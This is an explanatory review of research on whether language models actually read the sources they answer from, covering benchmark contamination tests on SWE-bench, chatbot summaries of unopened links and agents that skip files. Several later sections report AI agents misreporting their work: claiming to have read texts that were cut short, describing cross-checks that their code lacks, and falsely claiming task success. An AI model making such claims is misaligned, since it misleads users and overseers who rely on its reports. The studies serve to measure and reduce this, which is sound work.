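*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) cites several studies in which scores based on titles and abstracts were at least as accurate, compared with human judgments, as scores based on full texts.

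One possible explanation is that the task requires little reading. Abstracts contain a study's main claims, and Kousha and Thelwall suggest that the details in the full text may only distract the model. Models also agree only weakly to moderately with experts on the quality of a paper, so there may be little agreement for the full text to improve. Even a model trained to compare papers has trouble judging them. The 7-billion-parameter system in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) learned partly from comparisons of titles and abstracts. It picked the machine-learning conference submission with the higher review score from a pair 64 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

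The other interpretation is that the models had the full paper but made little use of it. Kousha and Thelwall describe an experiment by Kaneko in which a program repeatedly reworded the abstracts of 640 manuscripts and left the rest of each paper unchanged. Three models then rated the full papers higher. The abstract evidently strongly influences the rating even when the model has the whole text.

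In Thelwall's study, the body of the paper did affect the models' scores. The full text raised the average score by 0.15 stars for GPT-OSS-120B and by 0.25 for Gemma, and it changed which topics did relatively well. It's not clear whether the models responded to the quality of the research or just to a longer and more detailed text. Researchers could test this by keeping the abstract and adding a serious flaw to the methods section. If the score stayed the same, the model would have missed a flaw that a careful reader should notice.

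The result also depends on which question the model has to answer. With only an abstract, a model can do little to check the description of the study. Kousha and Thelwall found that abstracts with phrases such as "the first attempt" scored about 0.1 stars higher on average, although papers that use such phrases may be more original. They also cite a study in which models mostly failed to identify well-known retracted papers from their titles and abstracts. Abstracts also leave out many practical details. For example, papers usually state near the end whether the data are available to other researchers, so a model that has only the abstract would have to guess from what is normal in the field.

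## Using identifiers to check for contamination

Many benchmarks are public, so a model may have trained on the questions or answers later used to test it. This is known as *contamination*. Outsiders without access to the training data have to look for signs of contamination in what the model writes. One way is to give the model an identifier for a test item and see whether it can reproduce the item.

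This check works best when the identifier gives almost no information about the item. For example, `django__django-11099` identifies a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Django is a popular framework for building websites, and 11099 is the number of the code change that fixed the bug. A programmer who had never seen this change could tell only that it concerns Django and, because the numbers run in order, roughly how old it is. If a model answers that the change stops usernames from ending in a line break, it can hardly have inferred that from the identifier and must have recalled either the change or a text about it.

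The same bug report is titled "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". A competent programmer could write the fix from that title, so a model that writes it shows some programming skill but provides little evidence about its training data.

A meaningless label can lead a model to text it has memorised. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, arbitrary numbers worked even better than titles as prompts for memorised Wikipedia paragraphs. But the number must appear with the text in the training data, so a model could have memorised a bug fix and still fail to connect it to its task number.

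### Prompts that name a dataset

An early version of this check used dataset names. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) took ten items from each of 14 parts of seven datasets, such as the training or test part of a collection of film reviews. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the beginning of each item and the names of its dataset and part, and told the model to finish the item exactly. A second prompt left out the names.

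One item came from WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that tests whether the second sentence follows from the first. The first sentence describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree and continues, "It waited at the top." When the prompt included the dataset's name, GPT-4 gave the correct second sentence, "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence about the cat and the dog.

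Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain such an improvement, since the prompts differ only in the names. But a model can also infer the format from a dataset's name. The second sentences in WNLI replace a pronoun with a noun, so a model that knows this could produce the cat sentence without training on that item. The results for GPT-3.5 suggest that this happens. Naming WNLI significantly increased the overlap with the real sentences in both parts of the dataset, but two experts who read the completions found too few close matches to call either part contaminated.

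Their more reliable method counts a part as contaminated if the model completes at least one of the ten items exactly, or two almost exactly. With GPT-4 judging the matches, the method agreed with the experts on all 14 parts for GPT-4's completions and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5's. The experts found only one contaminated part for GPT-3.5, and the method missed it, so a program that always answered "not contaminated" would have done equally well. The experts applied the same rule to the same completions, so their agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognise a match, but nobody could check the verdicts against the training data.

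Golchin and Surdeanu ran one test in which they knew the model had seen the data. They further trained GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets, together with the datasets' names, and it then reproduced at least one item from each dataset exactly. Their method can therefore detect deliberate, recent exposure.

Golchin and Surdeanu also used an older prompt to request the first items of a named dataset. This is closer to a pure identifier test, because the model doesn't get the beginning of any item. GPT-4 described features such as the data format but never produced the items, even for datasets that it seemed to have memorised. The researchers suspect that filters against reproducing copyrighted text were responsible.

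### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a bug report, or *issue*, and the project's code from before the fix. The model must change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The developers' original fix is the *gold patch*. In 2024 OpenAI selected 500 of the tasks, with the help of software engineers, to form SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

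GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was an early sign of contamination. In one task, the tests required a setting named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django's release notes. If so, GPT-5.2 was recalling text about the fix, and could have done so without being trained on the benchmark.

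OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 had the task number, the issue, the gold patch and the tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. It could also write the opening words of the other model's reply. One judge model rated how much new information the questioned model revealed, and a second checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest cases and published one for each model.

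| Model | Task | Information in the prompt | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | `django__django-11451` | The task number and most of the issue's title, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing | The full title, the file, the function and the two new lines of code |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | `astropy__astropy-13236` | The task number and the purpose of the change, which was to stop an automatic conversion of certain data | The file, the function, a comment in the code and the four lines below it |
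| Gemini 3 Flash | `django__django-11099` | The task number only | The subject of the issue, both changed lines and their position in the file |

Gemini's answer is by far the best evidence of the three. It got the title slightly wrong, but its changed lines and line numbers match the gold patch. Even a model that had memorized every change to Django but none of the change numbers would pick the right change only about once in 11,000 tries, or somewhat more often if it estimated the change's date from its number.

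GPT-5.2 had a hint that contained half the fix. Its code also checks for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. The new lines exactly match those in the gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put them above the code that looks for the username under another name, when they belong below it. With the check in the wrong place, some logins could stop working on a site that identifies users by email address. OpenAI calls the output the exact gold patch, though GPT-5.2 labeled its version approximate.

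The Claude example is weaker than OpenAI suggests, because it doesn't show that Claude had trained on the fix or on the benchmark. The gold patch deletes the comment and the four lines that Claude recited, so they were part of Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, before anyone fixed the issue. Claude had evidently memorised some of Astropy's code, but the prompt had already stated what the fix did, and in the normal test Claude would be given the old code anyway.

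In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) gave the same three issues to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in five separate sessions each. For each of the two Django issues, Claude wrote the same patch every time, in about five seconds and without any reasoning. These patches passed all the tests even though Claude could not see the code. For the Astropy issue, it reasoned first and wrote five different patches. Song counts the Astropy case as a false alarm, although the different model and prompt may also explain the result.

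Identical answers don't prove recall either. When a fix is only one or two short lines, a model may arrive at the same version every time. On another Astropy task, Claude wrote nearly the same patch in all five sessions, but these patches had little in common with the gold patch. Song thinks Claude had memorised a different solution, which is possible but hard to check.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. With three models and 15 turns per task, GPT-5 could send up to 22,500 prompts, and the published examples are among the best results. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch from it. OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. (OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks are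 broken, which is a separate problem.)

### Four grades of recall

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, provide the rates that are missing from OpenAI's audit. They divided each issue in SWE-bench Verified into pieces of information, from general to specific. The model started with the task number and a few of these pieces, and received more in later rounds if the experts running the test thought it useful. It never had access to the code, the gold patch or the tests. The experts graded what the model added to the information in the prompt:

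- no valid recall
- the files or the names in the code that the fix affects
- the logic of the repair
- actual lines of the patch, or details of the tests

Every model showed some recall on more than 65 per cent of the tasks, and recalled the patch or tests on more than 18 per cent. The second figure is much better evidence of contamination. A programmer who knows Django well can often guess the right file from part of an issue, and sometimes the repair as well. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the test on issues too new to be in the models' training data, so it is unknown how much of the 65 per cent comes from guessing.

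They did use newer issues in another experiment, in which they changed how each project looked without changing what the code does. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it. With all these changes, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 46.8 to 35.6 per cent. On 110 tasks dating from after the model's release, the success rate stayed at 17.3 per cent.

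This suggests that the model benefits from familiarity with the older projects, and that the changes don't simply make every task harder. But 17.3 per cent of 110 is only 19 tasks. A proportional fall would have been four or five tasks, which chance variation could easily hide.

Three models were also tested on each change separately. Rewording the issues made no difference to two of them and lowered the third's score by two points, while renaming things in the code lowered all three scores by between 6 and 7.4 points. The models therefore seem to rely more on familiarity with the projects' code than on familiarity with the benchmark's exact wording.

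### Naming the right file without the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a project's name and the full text of an issue, without access to the project's code or file list, and asked them to name a file that the fix would change. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 76 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Because an issue's text can reveal a lot about where the bug is, Liang and colleagues ran the same test on several comparison sets.

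| Source of the issues | Issues | o3 | o3, where the issue gives no file path | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 63% | 64% |
| More recent issues from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 47% | 50% |

The paper's text gives a maximum of 53 per cent for the other projects, although its chart goes up to 56. Either way, the models did clearly better on SWE-bench Verified.

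Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised individual tasks and are also biased towards the 12 projects in the benchmark. The averages support only the first conclusion. On recent issues, the models did no better with the benchmark's projects than with the seven projects outside it, so the advantage seems to come from the older issues rather than the projects.

The drop on recent issues could have other causes. Developers move and rename files, so a model that memorized an older layout would give the wrong path. The recent issues may also be harder. On the other hand, the models could have trained on some of the recent issues too, since most of them were written after SWE-bench was created but not necessarily after the models' training cutoffs.

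The comparison shows how easy the task is without contamination. If a model identifies the right file about half the time for issues it has probably not memorised, one correct answer is weak evidence that it memorised that issue.

Two further tests required the models to write code. In one, they wrote whole functions that Liang and colleagues had removed from a file. On SWE-bench Verified, 35 per cent of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote also appeared in the gold version, compared with 18 per cent on recent issues from the same projects and 14 per cent on other projects. In the other test, the models continued the code from just before each change. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12 to 32 per cent of the tasks, but this test had no comparison set, and some of the passages may have been only a line long.

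### Completing text that was not in the training data

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found that even exact wording, which seems like the safest evidence of contamination, can mislead. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce from the first, about 150,000 of them for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then removed these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

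The new models could still complete about 40 per cent of the passages exactly, mostly because the data still contained near-copies, such as versions with different punctuation or slightly different wording. After Liu and colleagues removed all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, models could still complete about 1 per cent of them. These were mainly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

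The researchers started with passages that a model could already complete, so the 40 per cent overstates how often a model completes arbitrary text it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues found a far lower rate with recent Wikipedia passages.

If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage, its training data almost certainly contained that text in some form. The source could be the official copy of SWE-bench, but the Django fixes in that benchmark also appear in Django's public code and many copies of it. Training on any of these makes the test less fair, so a match is evidence of a problem even though it doesn't show that the developer trained on the benchmark itself.

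Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could hide a model's exposure to a text from the usual checks. They trained models on hundreds of damaged versions of a new text, for instance with half the tokens replaced at random. The models learned to reproduce the original, even though no damaged version contained a piece of it long enough to trigger an overlap search.

### How much a match should change one's mind

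The value of a match can be calculated with Bayes' rule. Suppose that before the test, a researcher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model trained on a particular task. If it did, it will reproduce the task 40 per cent of the time. If it didn't, it will still produce something that counts as a match 2 per cent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) After a match, the probability of exposure is

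P(seen | match) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02) = 0.12 / 0.134 ≈ 0.90

After a miss, it is

P(seen | miss) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.18 / 0.866 ≈ 0.21

A match is strong evidence that the model trained on the task. A miss lowers the probability of that only from 30 to 21 per cent, because the model would miss more than half the time even if it had trained on the task.

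Now suppose that the label is a descriptive title, and that a model with no exposure could produce a match 30 per cent of the time:

P(seen | match) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.12 / 0.33 ≈ 0.36

The same correct answer now raises the probability only from 30 to 36 per cent. The file test gives about the same result with real numbers. If o3's 76 per cent is the rate for tasks it has seen and its 59 per cent on recent issues is the rate for tasks it hasn't, one correct file also raises the probability from 30 to 36 per cent. (The real rates are probably further apart, since each set may contain both kinds of task.)

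A match is weaker evidence of contamination if the model had several attempts. With a 2 per cent chance per attempt, a model that had never seen the task would produce at least one match in 15 independent attempts about 26 per cent of the time. Even if a model that had seen the task always produced at least one match in those attempts, a match would raise the probability that the model had seen it to only 62 per cent, instead of 90. This matters little for Gemini's answer, which would be extremely unlikely by chance even in 15 attempts, but more for vaguer matches, such as a plausible account of how the repair works.

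Testing several tasks gives stronger evidence both for and against contamination. Suppose that the model trained on either all of a benchmark or none of it, and misses ten tasks in a row. With a match rate of 2 per cent for unseen tasks, the probability of exposure falls from 30 to about 0.3 per cent. But this assumes that the misses are independent, and a filter that blocks recitation would cause all ten. Such a filter may explain why GPT-4 failed to list the items in any dataset.

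### Controls that make the test useful

What matters most is how often the model matches items it never saw in training. The direct way to measure this is to run the same prompts on items published after the training cutoff. These items should be similar to the older ones in difficulty and length, and the model should get the same number of hints and attempts on both. Without this comparison, a match rate like 65 per cent is hard to interpret. *EvalSafetyGap* also recommends analysing false positives and recording how long before the model's training cutoff the benchmark was released.

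*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the same survey of AI evaluation, also lists exactly which material was involved in the contamination among the details to record, which would distinguish a benchmark's own files from the public code behind it.

The match rate for new items may not be zero. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model guesses a hidden wrong option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers applied it to newly written questions, which no model could have memorised, and suspect that patterns in some of them still helped models guess the option. For instance, if the visible options are 10, 20 and 30, then 40 is a good guess.

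The identifier should also reveal as little as possible about the document. A task number alone is better than a number with a hint, and even a dataset's name can give a hint if it reveals the format. When a hint is unavoidable, researchers could repeat the prompt with the wrong task number. If GPT-5.2 produced the same patch from the username hint and a different number, the original number would have contributed nothing.

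One method uses the order of questions in a benchmark file instead of an identifier. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that this order is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never processed the file should assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. If it assigns the published order a higher probability, it has probably trained on the file. The test gives a proper statistical error rate, but it can't detect questions that entered the training data one at a time or in different words.

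Finally, the match should depend on exact details that a good programmer wouldn't come up with independently, such as an oddly worded comment or an arbitrary name. For a bug fix, the fix should have added these details. Claude recited the Astropy comment exactly, but that comment was already in the code before the fix.

### Comparing finished solutions with the originals

Some benchmark developers instead look for memorisation in a model's finished solutions. This is easier because the solutions already exist, but the model had the full task when it wrote them, so some overlap with the original is normal. Two competent programmers given the same instructions will write some of the same lines.

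*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compares successful solutions with the gold patches on two kinds of programming task. When models reorganised existing code, the overlap in added lines averaged 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4, where 1 means identical sets of lines. When models wrote new tests, the average was 0.08 to 0.11. The researchers found no clear evidence of memorisation but acknowledge that this doesn't rule it out. They report only averages, and an average of 0.51 could include a few solutions copied almost completely.

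Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, gave models 186 tasks that each required building a complete program from a written specification, without internet access. They measured how much of each model's code, in sequences of 12 tokens, also appeared in the original program. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the overlap was above 50 per cent on 24 to 30 tasks and reached about 98 per cent on at least one, which is more than a specification can explain. GPT-5.6 Sol's overlap never exceeded 14 per cent, although it solved 61 per cent of the tasks, so a model can solve many of them without reproducing the original code.

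High overlap did not guarantee success. On the tasks where more than half of the code matched, Opus 5 did 9.6 points better than on the rest and Opus 4.8 did 5.3 points better, while Fable 5 did 0.6 points worse. *Excess Separability* cites earlier work by Magar and Schwartz that likewise distinguishes memorising a test item from answering differently because of it. An identifier test can detect only the memorisation. Finding out whether it raised the score would still require comparing the model's results on memorised tasks with its results on equally difficult new ones.

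## Assistants and agents that answer without reading the source

A researcher who runs a no-document baseline knows that the model didn't have the text, but someone who pastes a link into a chatbot usually doesn't know whether the program opened the page. The answer may look much the same either way, because a model can write a plausible summary from the URL alone.

### Summaries of pages that did not exist

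In March 2023 ChatGPT could not access the internet, but many users thought it could because it produced a summary when they pasted in a link. In *ChatGPT couldn’t access the internet*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) tested it with four made-up addresses on the domain of Ars Technica, a technology news site.

| Year in the address | Words in the slug | ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|---|
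| 2023 | Taylor Swift is secretly a panda | Refused, because the article was fictional |
| 2023 | Taylor Swift discovers new breed of panda | Refused, because the article was fictitious |
| 2023 | Taylor Swift argues for science education | Refused, because March 2023 was in the future |
| 2021 | Taylor Swift argues for science education | Wrote a summary |

The summary described a tweet by Swift about a science teachers' conference and her earlier support for the 2017 March for Science. When Willison gave the same URL to GPT-4, a newer model, it described an opinion piece by Swift in Ars Technica. Both versions fit the slug, but they differ on what Swift did.

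The refusals could also mislead a user. None of the four pages existed, but ChatGPT rejected only the two whose addresses looked implausible. Changing the year from 2023 to 2021 was enough to get a summary instead of a refusal. Because ChatGPT seemed to have recognised two fake articles, Willison briefly wondered whether it could open links after all.

Willison suggests a similar test for anyone who thinks a chatbot has read a page. The user adds some words to the address, checks that no page exists at the new address, and asks for a summary again. If the model writes a summary that fits the new words, it must have inferred the content from those words and general knowledge, because there was no page it could have read or memorized.

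This proves that the model will summarize a page it hasn't read, but not that its summary of the original address also came from the slug. ChatGPT also listed Intel processors when given the address of a real Microsoft page, and it may have remembered many of them from training. A chatbot with a working browser could read the real page and fall back on the slug only when the altered address returns an error. Anyone running this test should also check that the altered address leads nowhere, because some sites find articles by a number in the address and ignore the words.

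The problem persisted after ChatGPT gained a browser. *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* (Willison, 2024) describes how Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, gave ChatGPT a link to one of his articles in May 2024 and received an entirely invented summary. The Verge had blocked ChatGPT's browser in its robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated programs may fetch. ChatGPT presumably failed to open the page and wrote the summary from the web address instead of reporting the failure.

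Patel could tell that the details were wrong because he had written the article. Most people who ask for a summary haven't read the page, so they are less likely to notice such errors. Users also had more reason to trust ChatGPT in 2024 than in 2023, because by 2024 it could often open links.

### Blocked, missing and shortened pages in 2026

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested how the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI fetch and use web pages. They put pages containing unguessable codes on their own sites, then asked GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 for the codes through the companies' APIs.

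Of the three, a block like The Verge's would now probably stop only Anthropic's service, the only one that requested robots.txt. OpenAI's position is that the file may not apply when a user has asked for the page. (The test sites allowed every visitor, so the experiment shows which services check the file but not what they do when it contains a block.)

After the researchers fixed a page that had returned an error, the services could keep reporting the error. Anthropic's did so for up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's fetched the page again after about 25 minutes, but in 70 per cent of those trials its answer still quoted the old error.

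An outdated error message is better than an invented summary because the user at least knows that something went wrong. But a model can't infer a random code from an address, so these questions gave the services little opportunity to invent a convincing answer. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the services invent a summary when a page fails to load, so their study does not show that the services have solved Patel's problem.

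A user is less likely to notice that part of a page is missing. xAI's service used only the first half megabyte of a long page and did not tell the user. Most pages are shorter than that (the median homepage in the study was 158 kilobytes), but a long report may not be. None of the three services could use text loaded by JavaScript, and many sites load their main text this way. From such a page, a model might get the title and little else.

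The services also reuse stored copies. After a page changed, answers from Anthropic and xAI could reflect the old version for a day or more. So if a summary doesn't match the page, the model may have read an earlier version rather than made something up.

Sometimes a model's tool misreports how much text it has searched. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compares two wordings of a search result for a transcript of 1,261,167 characters. The tool had searched only the first 1,000,000 characters for a Polish word and had not found it. The misleading wording describes this as a search of the full text and permits the model to report that the word is absent from the transcript. The clear wording gives the limit and warns against such a report. A model that accurately repeats the misleading result would make an unsupported claim about the last fifth of the transcript.

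### Papers that an agent found but did not open

An *agent* is a model that works in steps and chooses which tools to use, such as a search engine or a file reader. It can have access to a source and still not open it.

In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave an agent 540 questions, each with one research paper as its answer. The agent had one tool that searched for papers and returned a list, and another that searched inside a chosen paper and returned up to three excerpts. The researchers checked the logs to see whether the right paper had appeared in a list and whether the agent had tried to look inside it (labeled "opening" in the table).

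| Result | Search with the whole question | Search with keywords | Keywords, with forced reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96 | 133 | 133 |
| Wrong, right paper never listed or opened | 333 | 64 | 62 |
| Wrong, right paper listed but not opened | 67 | 277 | 273 |
| Wrong, right paper opened | 44 | 66 | 71 |

(A technical error removed one run from the last column.)

Keywords made the search much better, but the agent often failed to open the right paper after the search returned it. In 47 per cent of the cases where the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent never opened it. It presumably decided from the entry in the list that the paper was not worth opening. If so, it used metadata to infer what the paper did not contain.

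The published counts also show that the agent was correct far more often when it opened the right paper. With keyword search, it opened the right paper on 191 questions and answered 125 of them (65 per cent) correctly. On another 285 questions, the search listed the right paper but the agent did not open it, and it answered only 8 correctly. This gap suggests that forcing the agent to read could help, but it overstates the benefit of opening a paper because the agent tends to open papers that already seem to fit the question.

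Li and Zhao tested forced reading by making an agent look inside a paper after each search before it could search again or answer. If the agent tried to skip this step, the program opened the highest-ranked untried paper in the latest search results. The agent made 27 per cent more searches inside papers, but its score did not change. It answered 73 questions correctly in both conditions, another 60 only with forced reading, and a different 60 only without it.

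The main reason is that the program usually forced the agent to open the wrong paper. Only 22 of the 1,720 forced searches (1.3 per cent) were inside the right paper, compared with 11 per cent of the searches the agent chose itself. On 10 of those 22 questions the agent also opened the right paper on its own, so forcing made a difference on only 12. Each forced search also used up one of the agent's 30 turns, and the number of runs that reached this limit rose from 36 to 66.

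The 60 answers that became correct under forced reading and the 60 that became incorrect may have changed by chance, because Li and Zhao ran each condition only once and an agent may get different questions right when it repeats the same test. The difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so forced reading could still have a small effect.

### Answers given before any reading

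Requiring agents to open a passage before answering helped in some of the experiments in *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026). The agents answered questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each search returned short snippets from up to five passages, and the agent could then open a passage in full. GPT-5-mini, at its lowest level of reasoning effort, often answered without opening any. The researchers reran those questions, requiring the agent to open at least one passage before it answered.

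| Question set (1,000 questions each) | Answered with nothing opened | Correct with nothing opened | Correct with forced reading | Gain over the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 215 | 58.1% | 73.0% | 3.2 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 261 | 42.1% | 62.1% | 5.3 points |
| MuSiQue | 617 | 22.5% | 37.4% | 9.4 points |

On HotpotQA, the agent was right more than half the time without opening a passage. It could have used the snippets, its memory or both, so a correct answer is poor evidence that an agent read its source.

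Forced reading worked better here because the agent usually opened a useful passage. On the two question sets where the researchers could check, 94 per cent of forced reads opened a passage that supported the right answer, compared with 1.3 per cent in Li and Zhao's experiment.

The benefit also depends on whether the agent would have read something anyway. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini rarely skipped reading, and the rule changed its accuracy by 0, −7 and −4 points on samples of 100 questions from the three sets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it lost 7 points, the share of runs that reached the ten-step limit rose from 15 to 35 per cent. All eight answers that went from right to wrong came from runs that reached the limit.

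Roh and Han found it less effective to add the top passage to the agent's input without making the agent open it. Accuracy changed by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points. They think the agent's decision to read may matter, but they don't consider this proven.

More reasoning doesn't always lead to more reading. Medium reasoning effort made GPT-5-mini more likely to read the source, but when Gemini 2.5 Flash was allowed up to 1,024 tokens of hidden reasoning, the share of questions it answered without reading rose by 6 to 43 percentage points. It also answered 44 to 73 fewer questions correctly per thousand. Both models are small and fairly old, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

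### False claims of reading

An agent that skips part of a source may still claim to have read all of it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) examines 800 runs in which agents carried out whole research projects. In one, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro compared how two older texts, by Dugdale and Estabrook, treated heredity and environment. The agent reported that it had "coded in full" both texts, meaning it had sorted their content into categories, but the log shows that the text it fetched had been cut short.

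The report also described a cross-check based on 30 remarks about environment and 14 claims about heredity. The agent's code contained no such lists, only 21 features that the agent itself had scored. An automated grader still gave the project full marks on every criterion because it did not compare the report with the code.

Another agent needed growth figures from a study whose tables were images that its fetch tool could not read. The tool refused to estimate the numbers, but the agent estimated them anyway from an assumed baseline and used them to calculate effect sizes with confidence intervals. It labeled this step a reconstruction in its code, but the final results looked much more precise than the evidence allowed.

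Fei and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often it occurs when agents review a set of files. They gave 12 models five such tasks, including a security audit of a billing service. The files were short enough to fit in each model's input, but in 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread.

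Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8 per cent included a false claim to have read everything, 27.5 per cent didn't mention the gap, and only 19.6 per cent disclosed it. The share with either a false claim or an undisclosed gap ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna.

The test was lenient in one way, because a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Only 19.3 per cent of runs covered every such line. But Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates for everyday tasks may well be lower.

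The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could test whether agents identified them without reading the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it, but just 1.8 per cent of the time when they had seen only part of the evidence or none. Evidently, they could almost never guess what was wrong from file names and the rest of the project.

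In these tasks the agents could have read everything. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead used tasks that an agent could not complete as instructed, for example because a file was missing or the intended source was unavailable. An agent could still report accurately by admitting the failure or disclosing that it had used another source. The table gives the share of reports that falsely claimed or implied success.

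| Instructions | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the task and don't give up easily | 80.9% | 57.9% |
| Neutral | 73.6% | 57.9% |
| Report any limitations | 33.1% | 37.7% |

Asking for limitations helped a lot, but about a third of the reports were still false. Xu and colleagues reduced the rate of false reports further with a monitor that uses a model's internal activity to estimate how likely its report is to be false. When the risk is high, the monitor makes the agent check its own log. With neutral instructions, this lowered the rate to 16.4 per cent for Qwen and 19.3 per cent for Gemma. Both are small models, and stronger ones may behave differently.

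Xu and colleagues call the false reports "unfaithful" instead of "deceptive". A log can show that a report doesn't match what the agent did, but not that the agent intended to mislead anyone.

### Invented addresses

Patel's link led to a real article, and only the summary was invented. A model can also invent the link. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often ten models and research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do this. They tested each cited link and, if it was dead, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A dead link with an archived copy had once led to a real page, so they counted a dead link as invented only if it had no copy.

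By this measure, the models invented 3 to 13 per cent of the addresses they gave, depending on the model, and 5 to 18 per cent were dead, whether invented or once live. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented the largest share (13.3 per cent). For OpenAI's research agent, 10.1 per cent of links were dead but only 3.5 per cent appeared to be invented, so most of the dead links had once worked.

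Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but the rates could be too high. The archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved would count as invented if it later disappeared.

A model that writes web addresses from memory can easily produce dead links. In the earlier experiment with search queries, even the strongest models often gave the right site but the wrong page. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool that checks whether links work, the share of confirmed dead links in their final answers fell below 1 per cent.

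The same tool would not have caught Patel's summary, because the link worked. A working link doesn't show that the agent opened the page, since it could have copied the address from search results or recalled it from memory. In one of the projects that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent cited a Volkswagen web page as a primary source for the company's sustainability ratings. The log contains no fetch of that address, only failed attempts to open other Volkswagen pages. The ratings in the report probably came from search results or the model's memory.

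## Test designs that show whether a source was read

An answer is good evidence that a model read a source only if the model was unlikely to give that answer otherwise. A tester has to rule out memory, inference from the title and luck. Some designs do this by changing what the source contains, and others by choosing a source newer than the model's training data or recording which pages the model opened.

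### Invented values

A model without the source has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit number in it, compared with about one in six for the council vote in Northfield. The number is also absent from the training data, so the model can't have memorized it.

In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used invented values to test what agents do when they can't open a page. They built 161 fictional websites, including publishers, archives and shops, and wrote 225 requests in which a user gives the agent a link and asks for a value from that page. All exact copies of the page have the same value, while other versions of the work and look-alikes with similar titles each have a different one. The value in the answer therefore identifies the source, and a log of the agent's web requests shows whether the agent opened that page. If none of the visited pages contains the value,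 the answer counts as a fabrication.

Each request came in three forms. In the first, the link worked. In the second, a barrier such as a paywall blocked the page, but a legitimate copy or version existed elsewhere. In the third, the agent could reach no legitimate source and had to report that. An agent that always answers or always gives up does badly on this test.

| Model | Success with a working link | Success with a blocked page | Honest report when no legitimate source was available |
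|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.6% | 55.8% | 78.2% |
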